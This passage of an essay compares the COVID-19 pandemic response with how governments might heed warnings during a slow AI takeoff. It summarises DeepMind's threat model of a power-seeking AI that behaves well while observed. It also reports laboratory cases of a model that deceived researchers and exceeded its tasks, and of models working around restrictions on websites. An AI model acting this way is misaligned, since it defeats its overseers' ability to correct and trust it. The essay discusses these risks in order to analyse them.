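
Another danger is that governments might take the warning seriously and respond by speeding up AI development. Jacob Cannell pointed out that when physicists persuaded Western governments that an atomic bomb was possible, the governments raced to build one. The pandemic offers no parallel, because no government responded to COVID-19 by racing to produce a stronger virus.

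### What became of gain-of-function policy?

One reader asked whether Soares would have more confidence in warning shots if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The United States later banned federal funding for the most dangerous kinds of this research, but it took considerably longer than a year.

The US government had restricted gain-of-function research before. The Obama administration paused such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a review framework followed in 2017, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required agencies to stop funding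 "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which universities had already prepared for.

The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 with no new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had issued notices in May and June 2025 on suspending or terminating the work, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

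The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that are likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could do serious damage to society. The seven include making the agent spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Experiments that only might have such a result need a review by a new independent body. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years.

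Much of this is not yet in place. Counting from the policy's date of 20 July, agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension ordered in 2025 stays in force until the agencies' guidance and the new reviews are ready. NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules to cover all biohazards, and took comments on a draft until 19 October, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). Scientists have given the funding ban mixed reviews. Even some who wanted tighter rules fear that its vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

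Soares's "approximately nothing" is therefore out of date, but the ban supports his pessimism about AI in two ways. First, it came more than six years after the pandemic began, and a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could have finished by then. Second, the government took the easy route of refusing to fund the experiments. According to the policy, stopping privately funded experiments would take new legislation, and the government can only encourage other countries to stop theirs. Private companies fund most of the work on advanced AI, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to start by stopping privately funded work, which the United States has not yet managed for viruses.

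Ngo's remark that opponents of the research had once banned it but the ban "didn't stick" also needs qualifying, because the restrictions keep returning in new forms. Institutions have had to prepare for one set of rules only to see the next administration replace it. Changing restrictions are better than none, but a company could wait out an AI restriction that changed so often.

### Warning shots in DeepMind's threat model

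In 2022, Krakovna and her colleagues on DeepMind's alignment team described more precisely how a poor response to warnings could contribute to a catastrophe. In their threat model, training produces an AI system that pursues the wrong goal and seeks power to achieve it. Nobody notices, because the system behaves well while observed and researchers cannot read its reasoning. Decision-makers may then fail to understand the danger in time if society has responded poorly to earlier warning shots.

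The warning shots in this threat model are signs that AI systems can plan towards goals, understand their own situation or deceive their developers. Such signs might appear in a laboratory test without harming anyone, so they are much easier to ignore than full hospitals. The worry that they will be ignored is similar to the one in Krakovna's 2020 post, but the argument for it in the threat model does not rely on the pandemic.

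The DeepMind alignment team was less pessimistic about cooperation than Yudkowsky. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight team members' views on his list of reasons to expect disaster. His claim that the world cannot simply decide not to build general AI was among the most controversial. Of the four people who commented on it, three chose "unclear" and one mostly disagreed. One thought that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might buy enough time, and another thought that extreme things can happen in politics in extreme circumstances. A later summary of the team's position was firmer, stating that cooperation to avoid or slow down general AI was not impossible. Like Krakovna's original post, the summary treated success as possible but did not predict it.

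### The comparison goes public

The pandemic comparison reached a far larger audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI. Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed strange. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase.

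Krakovna had also used the word "overblown" for this attitude, but the word was so common in early 2020 that the overlap isn't evidence of her influence. Shumer also made a different argument. He used the pandemic to warn that change can arrive within weeks, which fits a medium takeoff at best, while Krakovna used it to ask why years of warning had achieved so little.

Pedro Pavón attacked the comparison in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, which put the readership of Shumer's essay at over 70 million. He argued that COVID-19 was biological and spread fast regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability law. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform most workplaces in three weeks. The argument is less reassuring about safety, because the same slow institutions would have to respond to the danger,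 and an AI company can use its newest system internally without waiting for customers to buy it.

Other critics objected to different parts of Shumer's essay. In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan wrote that people in the technology industry had understood in February 2020 how fast a virus could spread because they were used to exponential curves. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that borrowed Shumer's title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI can now finish long, complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

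Some people still find the events of 2020 encouraging. In a LessWrong discussion of an interview with Yudkowsky, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one commenter saw almost no route to a ban on general AI but hoped that society might become wiser quickly, since attitudes to COVID-19 had shifted dramatically in about two weeks. Like Martin's late strong reaction, this hope depends on the evidence becoming obvious while there is still time to act on it.

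In January 2026, Roger Bate drew almost the opposite conclusion from the pandemic in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, written for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank that opposed lockdowns. He accepts that powerful technologies can do real harm, but warns that fear of AI could concentrate authority in institutions that are slow to admit mistakes and hostile to dissent. Bate and Krakovna agree that institutions failed in the pandemic. Krakovna was mostly thinking of governments that did too little, too late, and hoped for more competent ones, whereas Bate feared giving more power to the institutions that had failed. An AI regulator would have to convince people with both views of the pandemic.

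## What has happened since to the three advantages?

After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna posted a review beneath *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She still broadly endorsed the comparison and added new examples. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", although experience had shown that early lockdowns work much better. Canada and Britain banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there. People took a long time to agree that masks matter and that the virus travels through the air, and Krakovna saw that people in many buildings were still putting great effort into disinfecting surfaces.

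She also found hope in governments' response to Omicron, which she believed was generally faster than their response to the original virus. This suggested that institutions might get better at heeding warnings with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. Early AI disasters could then prepare governments for later ones. Official inquiries have since examined the pandemic with far more evidence than Krakovna had, and they support most of her account.

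### Planning for the wrong disease

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) says that many people in Britain and abroad were "dangerously mistaken" in 2019 to believe that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. The government had planned for influenza. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, nobody had properly tested it, and the government eventually abandoned it. Britain also had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly in a major outbreak.

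Krakovna had worried that lessons from one danger might not carry over to a slightly different one. British planners made a more basic mistake by preparing for a different disease altogether. But a testing system that could expand quickly would have helped against many infections, so some preparations are useful even when planners guess wrong about the threat.

The international record was no better. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that the World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned at its member states' request, counted 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since the 2009 swine flu. Governments never carried out most of the reports' recommendations. A commission in 2016 had proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, which is little compared with the estimated $60 billion that SARS cost. Some governments built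 stockpiles after 2009 but let them run down. Krakovna had complained that governments did not stock up. Letting stockpiles run down is arguably worse, because those governments had taken the right precaution and then stopped.

### The alarm of January 2020

On 30 January 2020, the head of the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, the organization's highest level of alarm. There were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and the WHO's emergency committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread. Most countries did little until March. By the time the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The Independent Panel called February "a lost month". It concluded that most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while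 the consequences were uncertain.

Krakovna expected AI to have no fire alarm. The pandemic had an official one, the emergency declaration in January, but most governments did not act on it. Many people apparently did not understand that this was the highest alert available, and according to Yudkowsky, an alarm works only if everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. If that is right, giving an AI regulator the power to declare an emergency would achieve little unless governments had agreed beforehand how to respond.

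The shortage of equipment also makes the wasted month seem a little more forgivable. In early February the WHO was already warning of four- to six-month delays for masks and protective suits, and by March factories could not meet demand. One country could have bought more in February, but they could not all have done so at once, so the neglect before 2020 probably mattered more than the wasted month.

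England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, a 48% reduction, if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or just after 16 March, a week earlier than it did, according to much-quoted modelling in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, said the Inquiry's executive summary overstated how certain this was. The modellers had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the estimate includes the effect of moving those measures too. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the summary was too definite but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

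Some researchers doubt that the main mistake was taking the virus too lightly. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that British statistics tended to overstate the risk from COVID-19 and understate the risk from the measures against it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed that ministers had not properly examined the wider harm a lockdown would do, but rejected the claim that imposing one in March 2020 was wrong. It also thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Early action could therefore have reduced the harm that worries Wood and colleagues, which supports Krakovna's emphasis on acting before everyone agrees.

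### Learning by repetition

The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did learn, but they needed several attempts. None of the four paid enough attention to the possibility of a second wave, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October 2020 that they needed further restrictions, but did not start a two-week lockdown until 23 October. Scotland did better that autumn by quickly imposing strict local measures. All four governments then failed to recognise the threat from the Alpha variant, which the Inquiry considered entirely foreseeable, and waited to act until infections were critical. After the Delta variant emerged in March 2021, they finally applied what they had learned and delayed the end of restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first.

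Delta supports Krakovna's hope better than Omicron, the example she chose. The Inquiry found that all four UK governments took a risk in the second half of 2021 that would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Even so, more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

These governments took about a year, and several waves of the same disease, to change their behaviour. A slow takeoff might produce a similar series of AI accidents, each enough like the last to learn from. If the accidents differ, or the second is much worse than the first, experience will help less.

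### Vaccines and the countries that did well

In the Independent Panel's study of 28 countries, those that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively did much better than those that waited. China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to contain the virus aggressively. Governments in the Asian countries that SARS had hit hardest had set up clear chains of command and central health agencies, and they quickly adapted their old plans to the new virus. Countries that had fought Ebola, a very different disease, also reused what they had built.

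Krakovna was wrong about SARS in the places it had damaged most, where governments did generalise from it. Governments that had watched from a distance mostly did not, even when they were rated as well prepared. The United States had the highest overall score on an international index of health security, but neither that index nor the other preparedness scores predicted which countries would do well. The Panel thought the scores gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly. Published AI safety plans could be just as poor a guide to how companies and governments would behave under pressure.

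Vaccines are the clearest success. Developing one can take 10 to 20 years, but Britain had developed one and authorised two more within a year of its first case. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Inquiry, attributes this success partly to decades of earlier research and to the government's willingness to pay for several vaccines knowing that some would fail. Her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study which estimated that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023.

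Some of the preparation was a direct response to the warning from the Ebola epidemic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit launched in 2017, was sponsoring vaccine candidates from Moderna and Oxford University by 20 January 2020, when there were fewer than 600 known cases in the world and the WHO had not yet declared an emergency. A fairly small group of funders and scientists had learned from experience and acted on a warning sign without waiting for a consensus.

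The inquiries do not discuss AI, but this success suggests that alignment researchers could make good use of a slow takeoff even if most governments waste it. The parallel is imperfect. Vaccine developers knew roughly what they needed to make, could run a trial to see whether it worked, and could then sell it. Alignment researchers have no comparable trial for a system more capable than its testers, and a company may lose money by acting on their findings.

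### Learning from early AI systems

AI provides a second, ongoing test of Krakovna's argument. American states have started to require some of the information that governments would need to learn from early failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and an Illinois law will add annual independent audits in 2028. The European Union, meanwhile, has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

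Incident reports could give governments the kind of information Britain lacked in early 2020, when it tested so few people that ministers did not know how far the virus had spread. But the laws only help governments find out what went wrong, and someone still has to act on the findings. The European delay could be useful if officials spend the time fixing badly designed rules, the kind Matthew Barnett had worried about.

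All of this is slow compared with progress in the technology. The length of task that AI can complete grows roughly tenfold each year, doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. If the trend continues, the first Illinois audits will examine systems that can handle tasks more than ten times as long as the systems of November 2026 can.

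### Warning signs from the laboratories

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The DeepMind team feared people would ignore this kind of warning, but OpenAI acted on it during a rapid series of releases.

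The sacrifice was fairly small. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Its decision is good evidence that a company will accept a delay of weeks, but little evidence about whether it would accept a delay of years while its rivals continued.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations as a precaution, but only after these actions had occurred.

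The US government has also shown it can move quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Officials therefore have more power over private AI products than over privately funded virus research. But withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it internally or building a stronger one.

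Outsiders may struggle to see what happens inside the companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. By contrast, Chinese scientists' genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus became public on 11 January 2020, and this openness led to the fastest development of diagnostic tests in history, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Scientists could share what they knew about the virus without making it more dangerous, but evidence about how an AI speeds up research may also help a rival build one.

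### Agreement about AI

Few politicians now ignore AI. In September 2026, President Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". By November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, though he still opposed strong regulation. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the midterm elections that month, mainly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

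Barnett was right that AI would get people's attention well before general AI arrived. But that attention has gone mostly to harms people can already see, and less to the stronger systems that may follow, much as Krakovna predicted. Wei Dai's prediction that AI would become politicised looks partly right, but AI does not yet divide the two parties neatly.

Specialists also disagree, even when they read the same evidence. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human help, less than a year away. Davidson (2026) wrote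 in *Updates from METR report* that he also expects AI research to be automated sooner than he had thought, but he only moderately changed his estimate that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow that progress.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was more cautious about METR's later tests. He was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work and thought researchers needed to do much more to understand it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The "no fire alarm" hypothesis predicts such disagreements. The measurements are getting more alarming, but informed people can still reasonably dispute each one.

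### Is this a slow takeoff?

By Christiano's economic definition, a takeoff has not visibly begun. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) reports growth of 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Investment in AI is supporting demand, but the IMF considers it an open question whether AI will raise productivity enough to increase what the world economy can produce.

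METR's measurements look very different. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rapid growth does not depend on exact task lengths.

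Progress on tasks with checkable answers may exaggerate how quickly AI is improving at everything else. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up with the reasoning models of 2024, but warned that this might not extend much beyond fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A company cannot hand over a whole job if AI does only the checkable parts well, which may be one reason AI has barely affected world output.

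The gap between the two kinds of measurement is consistent with more than one future. In a slow takeoff, businesses would gradually find uses for these systems and growth would climb towards 19% over the next several years. Alternatively, as Yudkowsky expected, AI could become extremely powerful inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed little. Christiano's test cannot distinguish between these until growth speeds up.

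If Mowshowitz's extrapolation and the IMF's forecast are both right, AI will take over its own development in 2027 while the world economy is still growing at an ordinary 3.4%. Governments could not then count on years of obvious economic upheaval to convince them of the danger, and would have to learn from evidence that is mostly available now. Takeoff could still be slow, because automated research might run short of computing power.
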